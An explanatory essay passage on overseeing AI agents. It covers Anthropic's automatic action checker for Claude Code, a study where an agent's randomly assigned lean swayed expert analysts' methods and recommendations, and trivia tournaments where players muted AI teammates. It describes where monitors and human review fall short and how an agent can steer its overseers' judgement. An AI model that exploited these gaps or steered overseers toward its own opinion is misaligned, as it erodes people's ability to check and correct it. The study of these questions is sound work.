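Anthropic reports that 62% of users have turned off permission checks at some point or told the program to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Anthropic's response was to have a second AI system check each action. Under Anthropic's published rules, the checker is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. It is never supposed to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. After a block, Claude looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

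The checker blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the total to 89.6%. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have chosen it to suit the work. All these figures come from the company that sells the product, but the gap in the experiment is large enough to be hard to explain away.

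The checker has some of what Carey wanted from a shutdown module, because it can overrule the agent without relying on the agent's estimate of the reward. But it is a language model, and nobody can verify it the way Carey hoped to verify a small piece of code.

The checker also replaces only part of what the human contributes. Almost anybody would want to refuse the commands in the experiment, but whether to throw out the papers depends on what one particular person values. A checker that has no information about that person can detect only that throwing things out is irreversible. It can make the agent stop, but the human still has to decide whether to throw the papers out.

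### Whose opinion is the answer?

An answer helps the robot only if it gives the robot new information. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, tested whether experts' answers provide any. They gave 50 professional analysts a realistic task to do with Claude Code. The analysts had to estimate an advisory programme's effect on the members of a farming cooperative, then recommend expanding or ending the programme. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, adds that the cooperative was fictional and the work took about an hour.

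The analysts had to make four choices of method, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its mind if the data clearly supported the other option.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where 50% would mean the agent had no influence. The coin tosses for the four methods alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

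The trial measures how much a person's answer depends on the robot. It doesn't measure how often people approve something bad, because both options were reasonable and going along with the agent wasn't an error. If the answer mostly follows the robot's recommendation instead of the true reward, the robot may mistake its own opinion for confirmation. A robot that used such answers to infer the human's preferences would become more confident without learning anything about them.

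The trial was small, and Cornelißen notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. Neither is likely to explain an effect this large. It was less clear whether the agent directly influenced the final recommendation. Its lean moved the choice by about 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

People can do much better than this. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents built on older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. In one part of the game, an AI teammate could answer before the humans did, and a wrong answer lost the team points. The humans couldn't review the answer first, but they could mute the AI for the rest of the game. They therefore faced the choice Herrmann and colleagues describe, whether to let a robot act alone on a set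 of future decisions.

Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting their AIs than they would have by leaving them on, and they got 79% of the gain available to someone who knew every answer in advance. But they muted too late 73% of the time, after the AI could already have lost them points. They muted too early 18% of the time, by almost ten questions in a round of twenty. A few early mistakes seem to have led them to give up on a useful AI.

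In the other part, the humans first agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AIs, each with an explanation and a confidence score, and then gave the team's final answer. The humans' first answers were right 43% of the time, a randomly chosen AI's answers 59%, and the team's final answers 82%. Humans who started with the right answer switched to an AI's wrong answer only 1.7% of the time, and those who started with a wrong answer failed to adopt an AI's correct one 3.9% of the time.

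The errors clustered where the AIs seemed to confirm a mistake. When one AI agreed with the humans' wrong answer, the team missed the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. The confidence scores barely helped, since teams that relied on them to choose were right only 52% of the time. A robot with private information would need to give humans more information than a confidence score.

The trivia players kept their own answers when they were right, while the analysts mostly adopted the agent's. The tasks differ in many ways. For one, trivia questions have correct answers that an expert may remember. The trivia players also had to commit to an answer before seeing the AIs' answers, whereas the analysts worked alongside an agent that was already arguing for one side. Neither study tested how much this difference in order affected the results.
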